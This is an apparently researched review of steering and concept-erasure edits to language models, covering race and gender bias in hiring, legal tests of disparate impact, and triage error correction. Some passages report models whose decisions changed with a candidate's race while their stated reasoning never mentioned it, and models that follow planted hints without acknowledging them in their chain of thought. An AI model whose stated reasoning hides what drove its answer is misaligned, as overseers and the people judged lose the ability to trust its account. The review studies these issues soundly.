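Race may also be correlated with something a hiring tool is supposed to use. Suppose a model's score averages 10 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones, regardless of race. If 80 percent of applicants in group A are qualified and 20 percent in group B are, the groups average 8 and 2. Linear erasure across the whole pool has to make these averages equal. It could add 6 points to everyone in group B, but qualified applicants would then average 16 in group B and 10 in group A. It could instead stop the score from distinguishing qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

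A proof by He and colleagues shows that when an attribute and a task are associated, an edit that linearly erases the attribute across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label. Perfect nonlinear erasure has an equivalent problem. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a classifier might be unable to recover gender across a whole dataset but could still recover it among the nurses in that dataset.

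He and colleagues also ran a test on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Because most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, probes that saw only the edited vectors reached 0.804, so an auditor comparing the two numbers would conclude that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. The edit also reduced a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

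A variant that equalizes the means separately for each diagnosis brought the detection score back to 0.865. It hid the tube no better from nonlinear probes, which still scored 0.767 among patients with the same diagnosis. To use this variant, the screening company would need labels for who is qualified, and those labels could be biased too.

If the company infers race from names, some applicants will be in the wrong group, and the edit will equalize the means of two groups of names. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that two common research benchmarks also use indirect race labels, which come from dialect rather than self-reports. The direction can also include features other than race. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave weight to other features even in a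 setup designed to make it learn only the intended concept.

### Reading an attribute and using it

Even a perfect probe result would not settle whether a model uses race, because a model can carry information that has no effect on its answer. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, and measured how its predictions changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the model's task depended on it. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that probes detected parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information did the most damage at layer 11. A provider whose model fails a probe test could therefore fairly reply that what the probe found does not affect the model's answers.

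Conversely, an attribute that linear probes cannot detect may still affect the output. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell give an example with four clusters of activations, one in each quarter of a plane. Group A occupies the top right and bottom left, and group B occupies the other two. If the clusters are equal, the group means coincide and a linear probe fails to separate the groups. But a classifier with four possible answers can compute a linear score for each quarter and choose the highest, and its answer reveals the group.

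In experiments on biographies, classifiers with four to eight possible answers recovered gender almost completely after linear erasure. The researchers had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, so the result shows how much can leak, not how much an ordinary classifier would leak. Ordinary yes-or-no classifiers for professions leaked much less information about gender. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, so the protection for yes-or-no classifiers does not automatically extend to it.

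If an edit removed all information about race, including nonlinear information, from everything that reaches the later layers, the outputs could not reveal race across the applicant pool. Race could still affect decisions among equally qualified people, according to a result by He and colleagues.

To test whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can remove it and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random projections hurt performance more than iterative nullspace projection did in two of three tasks, but never more than LEACE or a single mean projection did. A drop in performance after either of those two edits is therefore better evidence that the model used the attribute.

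### When linear erasure may be enough

Supporters of linear erasure can argue that nonlinear probes set the wrong standard. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, shows what an outsider could extract from the activations. But the model's own later layers may use race only linearly, and in that case giving each racial group the same mean activation could be enough to stop those layers from using it.

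There is some evidence that erasing linear information from a model's activations changes its behavior. When Belrose and colleagues erased linear part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model relied on the part-of-speech information. In another test, they used LEACE, their erasure method, to remove linear gender information from BERT's vectors for biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier was correct fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

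In the second test, the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Linear erasure may therefore work for a fixed model but lose much of its effect when later parts of the system adapt to the remaining information.

None of this shows that models use a concept only linearly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and geography. At a middle layer, a small neural network could recover more than 70 percent of the answers for every task, but the model's output matrix could recover none, and adding a difference-of-means vector there had no effect. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly at that stage. This evidence is limited because the method tests only one linear reading, the output matrix, and the answers might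 be linear along directions that this matrix does not use. Billa also describes a case in which no steering method can work, because the concept is not yet present at the chosen layer.

Geometry also limits how precisely an edit can target one concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so changing one concept must change at least one other. The same is true of any model that represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

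Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under standard assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce in the unedited model. The proof rules out only exact matches, so a steered activation may still be close to one that a prompt could produce. Even so, safety tests of the original model, however many prompts they used, never put it in exactly the state that the edit creates.

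### Guarantees against nonlinear classifiers

A guarantee against every possible classifier would be more useful to a regulator. A developer can erase an attribute perfectly by replacing every activation with the same vector, but this also erases everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on what can be kept: a perfectly erased activation can retain at most the information that the original contained beyond the attribute. The derivation assumes a finite set of possible activations and no overlap between the groups, so the bound suits a fixed vocabulary of word vectors better than the practically endless variety of résumés.

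Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can reliably hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could encode a person's race in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect.

Simai and colleagues set out conditions under which nonlinear erasure would be complete. They train one network to produce an erased vector and another to rebuild the original activation from that vector and the attribute. If the second network rebuilds the activation perfectly and the erased vector is statistically independent of the attribute, then no classifier can recover the attribute from the erased vector, and nothing else is lost. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the attribute. That would be false if the attribute were race and race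 were associated with an applicant's city or profession. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not meet the conditions.

Their results are still an improvement. On BERT's vectors for biographies, they reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56 percent, close to chance, while a second probe still identified professions with about 74 percent accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, two versions of the method in Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, kept profession accuracy at about 56 and 61 percent. These figures come from particular probes, so a stronger probe could still find more information about gender.

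### What a certificate of erasure could say

If the screening company used LEACE, it could truthfully certify the following:

- The edit applies to a named model file, at stated layers and token positions, and the company fitted it to a stated set of résumés with race labels inferred from names.
- On those résumés, the mean activations of the two groups coincide at each edited point. No linear classifier there can therefore achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant guess.
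- On a stated set of new résumés, the best linear and nonlinear probes reached stated scores, both across all applicants and among equally qualified ones.

Only the second item rests on a theorem. The company could not add that the model no longer detects race, because the probe scores apply only to the probes and résumés it tried. It also could not certify that race no longer affects who gets an interview, because that would require counting the tool's decisions.

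## Paired-résumé tests of edits that remove race and gender signals

A paired-résumé test compares decisions on résumés that differ only in the name or another sign of race or gender. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of White Americans received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a name is an imperfect signal of race because it also suggests education, income and citizenship.

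### Counting the pairs that disagree

The model gives both résumés in most pairs the same answer, so only the remaining pairs show a preference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White version gets an interview, c the number in which only the Black version does, and n the total number of pairs. The gap in interview rates is (b − c)/n. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs. They found that b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

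McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split. It computes (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which here is 509²/1,396, or about 186. If the names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

The same counts give (b + c)/n, the share of applicants whose result depends on the name in either direction. A model that rejected 20 people for having a White name and 20 others for having a Black one would have a gap of zero. Attempts to remove bias can produce this pattern. In tests of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that fairness instructions raised the share of decisions that changed with the patient's gender from 12.7 to 34.3 percent in one model and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent in another.

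### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked eight models, four open and four commercial, whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

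In a simple setting, the instructions worked, and the average race gap in each open model was below 2 points. The researchers then added a real company's name, job locations and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the average gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose to almost 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever realistic context produced a bias, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's text made little difference in the commercial models.

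The gap disappeared when the prompt asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding such unstated biases in hiring, lending and university admissions.

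*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found prompts unreliable. Telling models to ignore race and gender only partly reduced bias and sometimes reversed it. It also made their answers less like those they gave without that information. Deleting names from résumés is an alternative, but it leaves in details such as hobbies and languages. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that models can infer gender and ethnicity from these details in anonymized résumés, and that the details produced measurable differences in hiring outcomes.

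### The affine edit and its results

These failures are the main argument for changing the model's activations instead of its instructions. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint shift from the first section to race and gender at once. If r and g are a layer's race and gender directions, and m and k are their neutral values, the edit changes an activation v to:

v′ = v − (r·v − m)r − (g·v − k)g

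If r and g are perpendicular, the edit sets both components exactly to their neutral values. Otherwise, correcting one component also changes the other. Suppose r·g is 0.2 and an applicant's gender component is 3 above neutral. Removing those 3 units also lowers the race component by 0.6, so it ends up 0.6 below its neutral value. Karvonen and Marks do not describe a step that makes the directions perpendicular, so a provider that copies the method should check both components after the edit.

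The table shows results for the four open models with Meta's text. Race gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of a model's general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Largest race or gender gap after, under one instruction | Share interviewed, before and after | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
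| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7% to 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 79.6% to 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 83.1% to 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 53.5% to 67.0% | −3.71 |

Average gaps were typically below 1 point after the edit. The largest was 2.4 points, for gender in the Mistral model, down from 6.8. The edit also reduced average race gaps from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to less than 0.6 when the prompt included text from General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective.

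The best evidence that the edit acts on race comes from a test without candidates' names. The researchers added membership of a college alumni group to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard University, or mostly White, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, and the edit reduced the average gap to 2.1 points or less. College names can also signal prestige or region, but the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the smaller gap suggests that the models were inferring race.

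### What the averages leave out

The "under 2.5 points" result is an average in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, but the average over all four instructions was 0.7 points. In the college test, the same model favored candidates from the mostly White colleges by 4.5 points under one instruction. An employer would normally use a single prompt, so a regulator should ask for the result with that prompt.

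The samples were also small. Each race's interview rate under one instruction is based on about 222 answers, so changing a single answer moves the gap by 0.45 points. Suppose an edited model gave different answers within 20 of 222 résumé pairs, favoring each race in 10. The measured gap would be zero, with a standard error of √20/222, or 2 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 points either way. Averaging over four instructions narrows the interval, but Karvonen and Marks's formula treats the four runs as independent even though they use the same résumés, so their intervals may be too narrow.

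Equal rates can also hide a change in how many people the model accepts. Under the first instruction, the unedited Mistral model accepted 66 of 222 White versions and 98 of 222 Black versions. After the edit, it accepted 67 and 60. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the model rejected Black candidates it had previously accepted, and the small remaining gap favored White candidates. Under the same instruction, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 43 to 72 percent for White versions and from 56 to 73 percent for Black versions.

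Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. Bias correction can't fully explain the Gemma-3 result, because both rates ended well above where either started. A provider could compare the edited model's decisions with the original model's on résumés without names or other signs of race. If the edit only removed the influence of race, the decisions should be similar.

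The edited models still received the anti-bias instructions, so the results measure the combined effect of the edit and the instructions rather than the effect of the edit alone. Karvonen and Marks also report no random-direction control, which would have tested whether a similar change along an irrelevant direction also reduces the gap. The college test makes that possibility less likely but does not rule it out.

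### An edit that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a different edit. They tested two small open models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, on short invented profiles of university and job applicants, with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino and White Americans. Anti-bias prompts often made the models' decisions worse. A plain instruction not to discriminate more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and several stronger instructions made it reject every applicant.

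To build the edit, the researchers trained a search to find a group of directions, called a subspace, that carried information about race. Replacing one applicant's values in the subspace with another's was supposed to change the decision as if the applicants had swapped names. This worked in about 85 percent of test cases in Gemma. The researchers then replaced every applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

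The bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions for each profile, one per race, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It ranges from 0 to 50. The edit reduced Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions (57 percent) and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring (about 38 percent). In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias in admissions but increased it in hiring, from 26.8 to 37.8.

A low bias score could also mean that the edit had broken the model. Projecting the subspace out entirely made Gemma reject every applicant, which gave it a perfect score of 0 in hiring. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size had the same effect. Bias scores should therefore be reported with acceptance rates.

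The researchers next tried the admissions subspace on other inputs. It worked on job applications, reducing the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. It failed when they presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of prose, and Gemma's average acceptance rate fell from 41 to 4 percent. Layout may not be the only reason, since the prose prompt described a university that accepts 1 percent of applicants and the list prompt described one that accepts 20 percent. A subspace found with lists did reduce bias on prose.

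### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from the measurements. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every decision that depends on race, while in Karvonen and Marks's gap, decisions that favor one race offset decisions that favor the other. Gemma's hiring rate was 69.5 percent for White applicants and 62 percent for Black applicants before the edit, and 66 and 67.5 percent afterward. By Karvonen and Marks's measure, a 7.5-point gap favoring White applicants became a 1.5-point gap favoring Black applicants, which is about as good as many of their own results.

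The edits themselves also differ:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion parameters |
| What the edit changes | One race and one gender direction per layer | A subspace of 500 dimensions in Gemma, out of 2,048 |
| Where it applies | Every token and every layer | The last token at one layer |
| Source of the directions | Varied scenarios, separate from the test résumés | Profiles in the same format as the main test |

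Where the edit is applied probably matters. By the last token, the model has combined the applicant's name with the qualifications and is about to answer yes or no. A search for directions that can flip the answer may find some that represent the decision itself, and these could easily change with the wording of the question. An edit that covers every token can act on race before the model combines it with everything else. Replacing about a quarter of Gemma's dimensions is also more likely to disturb other information than changing two directions.

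Karvonen and Marks knew of the earlier result and deliberately took their directions from scenarios unlike the résumés they tested. But neither team varied model size, location and the number of dimensions separately, so the cause remains uncertain. A regulator therefore has no general rule for predicting which edits will work on a new prompt, and needs each edit tested on the prompts that customers use.

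### Later evidence on bias in hiring models

Research in 2026 has confirmed the direction of the bias more clearly than it has confirmed that the edit works. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on job postings that named the employer but did not describe its culture. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. These gaps are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with company text. That fits their view that context matters, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

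*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Across 177 occupations, models with this training selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White candidates, and women 13 percent more often than men. Most of the preference came from this training.

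The direction of the bias can depend on what the tester asks for. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for matched résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by about 1 to 3 percent. The male and female versions also contained different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which explain much of the gap. Even so, a provider that tests only interview decisions could miss a bias in salary estimates.

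In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted Karvonen and Marks's hiring task to look for bias inside models. They found a direction that tracks how expert a person seems, and adding it raised the hiring rate in Gemma-2 2B from 50 to 75 percent. In other tests, stating a person's race or gender sometimes shifted activations along this direction even when the model's text barely changed. If race affects an estimate of competence, an edit to the race direction might come too late to remove the effect. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, could prevent this, but none of these four studies repeated that edit to check.

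### When a gap of 2.5 points fails the four-fifths rule

A gap in percentage points does not show whether an edited tool would pass a legal test based on ratios. Under the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is normally a sign of adverse impact.

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
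| Invented, less selective employer | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 95% | Passes |
| Invented, selective employer | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 75% | Fails |
| Mistral before the edit, first instruction | 44.1% | 29.7% | 14.4 | 67% | Fails |
| Mistral after the edit, first instruction | 30.2% | 27.0% | 3.2 | 90% | Passes |
| GPT-4o, unedited, told to be selective | 12.6% | 6.3% | 6.3 | 50% | Fails |

A gap of 2.5 points fails whenever the higher rate is below 12.5 percent. Real employers are often that selective. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the callback rate for Black names was about 6.5 percent. Karvonen and Marks's edited models accepted at least about 27 percent of every group, so their results do not show whether the edit would pass at such low rates.

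The rule's future in the United States is uncertain. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to enforce Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Former EEOC leaders replied that this conclusion conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

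The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued it when National Law Review described the plan. Rescinding the guidelines would not change how other agencies use them.

Employers would still face legal risk without the Uniform Guidelines. Title VII itself covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that this liability would remain. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking for disparate impact.

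Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, which National Law Review describes as intentionally treating a person less favorably because of a protected characteristic. A paired test is relevant here too, because it shows when a model gives different answers for the same qualifications. Such a result does not by itself prove an employer's intent, but passing the four-fifths rule would not rule out intentional discrimination. The rule usually applies to real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so a provider needs figures from actual use as well as from paired résumés.

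### Groups, jobs and models outside the tests

Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. They did not test age or pregnancy, and their edit does not specifically target disability. Wang and colleagues found that trained models selected candidates with a disability 6 percent less often than otherwise identical candidates without one. A provider could add more directions to the edit, but would need to test each one.

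All of the résumés came from information technology. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that switching off race-related features reduced bias substantially for technical roles but could increase it for manual jobs.

The prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and the experiment covered one decision in a process that also includes ranking, interviews and human review. Human reviewers may not correct a biased tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 528-person experiment in which participants followed the recommendations of moderately biased AI up to 90 percent of the time.

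Karvonen and Marks measured bias in commercial models but edited only open ones, because outsiders cannot change the activations of a model whose weights are private. A commercial provider would have to run the edit itself and give a regulator enough access to check the results. The researchers also did not fine-tune the edited models, so their experiment does not show whether the edits would survive further training.

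## Transfer and error-correction trials in other tasks

In hiring trials, an activation-level edit is meant to make the same change for every applicant, which is to stop race from affecting the model's decision. Researchers have also tested edits in medical triage, mathematics, trivia and image generation. Some of these trials measure transfer, which is whether an edit works on data unlike the data used to create it. Others measure error correction, which is whether an edit can fix a model's wrong answers without changing its right ones. Edits have done better at transfer than at error correction.

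### Transfer to new datasets and languages

Some steering vectors work on data other than the data used to derive them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that changes a model's stated confidence. The vector was derived only from mathematics problems, but it also shifted stated confidence on three other sets of questions.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) covers conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt states. The researchers chose a direction and its strength on one dataset, then applied them unchanged to four others. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 21.2 points on all four, whether the edit favored the prompt or the model's own knowledge. Accuracy still remained low on one dataset, where the edit favoring the model's own knowledge raised it from 3.4 to 21.4 percent.

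*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a retention score for transfer between languages. The score compares an edit's average effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with its effect in English, each measured against the unedited model in the same language. A score of 1 means the edit keeps its full effect. The screening company could report a similar score for new kinds of job or new prompt formats.

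Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them. The edit was meant to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, acknowledge the hint. They built vectors from four kinds of hint and three datasets, then tested each vector on its own hint and dataset and on the others.

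The edit worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. Its acknowledgment of the professor hint rose by 26 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but by only 6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Acknowledgment hardly changed in Gemma-3 4B and rose slightly on one dataset in Qwen-3.5 9B.

Where the edit worked, it made little difference where the vector came from. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with how well that setting's own vector worked there (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly at all with how well the vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The strong correlations were partly due to shared test questions, and they fell to 0.41 and 0.75 with separate questions. The researchers attribute this drop to random noise in the smaller samples.

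A provider's results on its own development data would therefore have been a poor guide to results elsewhere. The study is limited because the researchers chose a different layer for each setting and relied on a single AI judge that they had not checked against human judgments. But like the hiring studies, it supports testing an edit where customers will use it.

Even when a model mentions hints more often, its reasoning may not have become more honest. On GPQA, the share of hint-following answers that failed to mention the hint fell only from 39 to 37 percent, so most of the extra mentions were in answers that had not followed the hint. The share fell much further on MMLU, from 31 to 5 percent.

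### How an average hides cases made worse

Suppose a model reads messages from ten patients who all need urgent care. It catches four of the emergencies and misses six. A provider tests two edits, with these results:

| Patients | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 5 and 6 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
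| 7, 8 and 9 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 10 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total caught | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Both edits raise the detection rate from 40 to 60 percent, so a regulator who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. Edit A fixes two cases and breaks none. Edit B fixes five but breaks three, so three patients whom the original model would have sent to a doctor no longer get that advice.

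Nguyen and colleagues published both counts. The table gives them for Gemma-3 12B with the professor hint, as shares of all answers.

| Dataset | Started to acknowledge the hint | Stopped acknowledging it | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 13% | 3% | +10 |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 |

On GPQA, the edit improved about 31 of 139 answers and worsened about 22. When the hint was instead about gaming the grader, the edit improved 15 percent of answers and worsened 15 percent, for a net gain of about 1 point.

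In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found the same problem across 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior. One set asked whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun built a separate vector for each behavior in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 new questions. On average the vectors had the intended effect, but in about a third of cases they made the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviors. The tests measured changes in the model's preference between two answers, and a small change would not always alter its choice.

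### Geometric warning signs

Braun also found two properties of the activations that predict which vectors will be unreliable. One is directional agreement. Each training question gives two activations, one with the desired answer and one with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average difference between them. If the differences point in roughly the same direction as their average, the vector represents most cases well. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

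The other property is how well the two groups separate along the direction. The measure is:

separation = distance between the group means ÷ √(average of the two groups' variances)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the group means along d are 9.2 and 4.2 and each group's variance is 1.96, so the separation is 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6. If the variance were 25, the separation would be only 1, and many group A résumés would fall among group B's.

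The vectors had larger average effects and pushed fewer cases the wrong way for behaviors with higher directional agreement and better separation. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, but this didn't solve the problem, since the resulting vectors were quite different but performed similarly overall. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors.

A provider can compute both measures with little effort, and a poor score would be a reason to expect problems with the edit. A good score is weaker evidence, because Braun tested only one model at one layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that a related measure, how accurately a probe could predict acknowledgment, did not predict the edit's effect across hints. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit had the smallest effect for the hint with the best probe score.

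### A trial on missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether edits could correct individual errors in medical triage. The researchers used 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were benign. Two models read each case and recommended what to do. Steerling-8B, the concept-bottleneck model from Guide Labs, caught 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct caught 65.

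The researchers then trained linear probes on Qwen's activations. The best one separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that the model contained the information it needed but often failed to act on it, and tried four ways of closing the gap:

- **Concept steering** changed the values of the 20 Steerling-8B concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
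- **Sparse-autoencoder steering** set 20 hazard-related features at Qwen's layer 14 to their average values in correctly detected hazards, or to twice those values.
- **Activation patching** added the difference between the mean activations of detected and missed hazards at layer 22, on the last token.
- **The truthfulness vector** used the same kind of difference at layer 23.

The table gives the main results. For Steerling-8B, the counts cover only the cases that a physician wrote for the study.

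| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
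| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Adjusting the hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. The best setting turned the hazard concepts off, although a developer trying to catch more hazards would expect to turn them up. The truthfulness vector at strength 10 gave the best result of the four methods, but left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

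### Problems with the triage trial

The probe's score may overstate Qwen's medical knowledge. The 200 physician-written cases contained 132 hazards and 68 benign cases, while the 200 real messages from Medicaid patients contained 12 hazards and 188 benign cases. A classifier that used only the source, labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message benign, would be right on 320 of the 400 cases and have an AUROC of about 0.83.

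The probe was right about 96 percent of the time, so it must have detected more than the source. But it could have relied on vocabulary, since the AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing. The appendix gives probe scores for all 28 layers but not for each source separately, which would be the simplest way to settle the question.

The researchers describe a 53-point gap between knowledge and behavior, but they calculate it from two different measures, subtracting the share of hazards Qwen caught (45 percent) from the probe's AUROC (98 percent). By overall accuracy, the probe scored about 96 percent and the model's answers 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

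Some hazards were wrongly counted as missed because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "contact your provider" and overlooked answers that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A refined version of the program reduced Qwen's count of misses from 79 to 39. The researchers note that the flaw affected both edited and unedited answers. However, they built the truthfulness vector from the original program's sorting of hazards into detected and missed, so the vector may partly represent a style of phrasing.

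Steerling-8B was a poor test of error correction because it could hardly do the task. It flagged 35 percent of hazards and 30 percent of benign cases. On the physician-written cases, it flagged 36 percent of hazards. Rerunning a model that flagged hazards at random at that rate would fix about 36 percent of the misses and break about 64 percent of the correct detections. The random-concept edit fixed 31 percent and broke 62 percent, so the edits may have done little more than reshuffle the answers.

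The sparse autoencoder was also weak. The researchers trained it on 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's much larger autoencoders. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But since editing even random features changed nothing, the edit may instead have barely altered the activations.

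The comparison of methods counts only hazard cases. An edit that made Qwen recommend an ambulance for everyone would fix all 79 misses and break none of the 65 correct detections. To rule this out, a regulator would need to know how many of the 216 benign cases Qwen had correctly cleared became false alarms.

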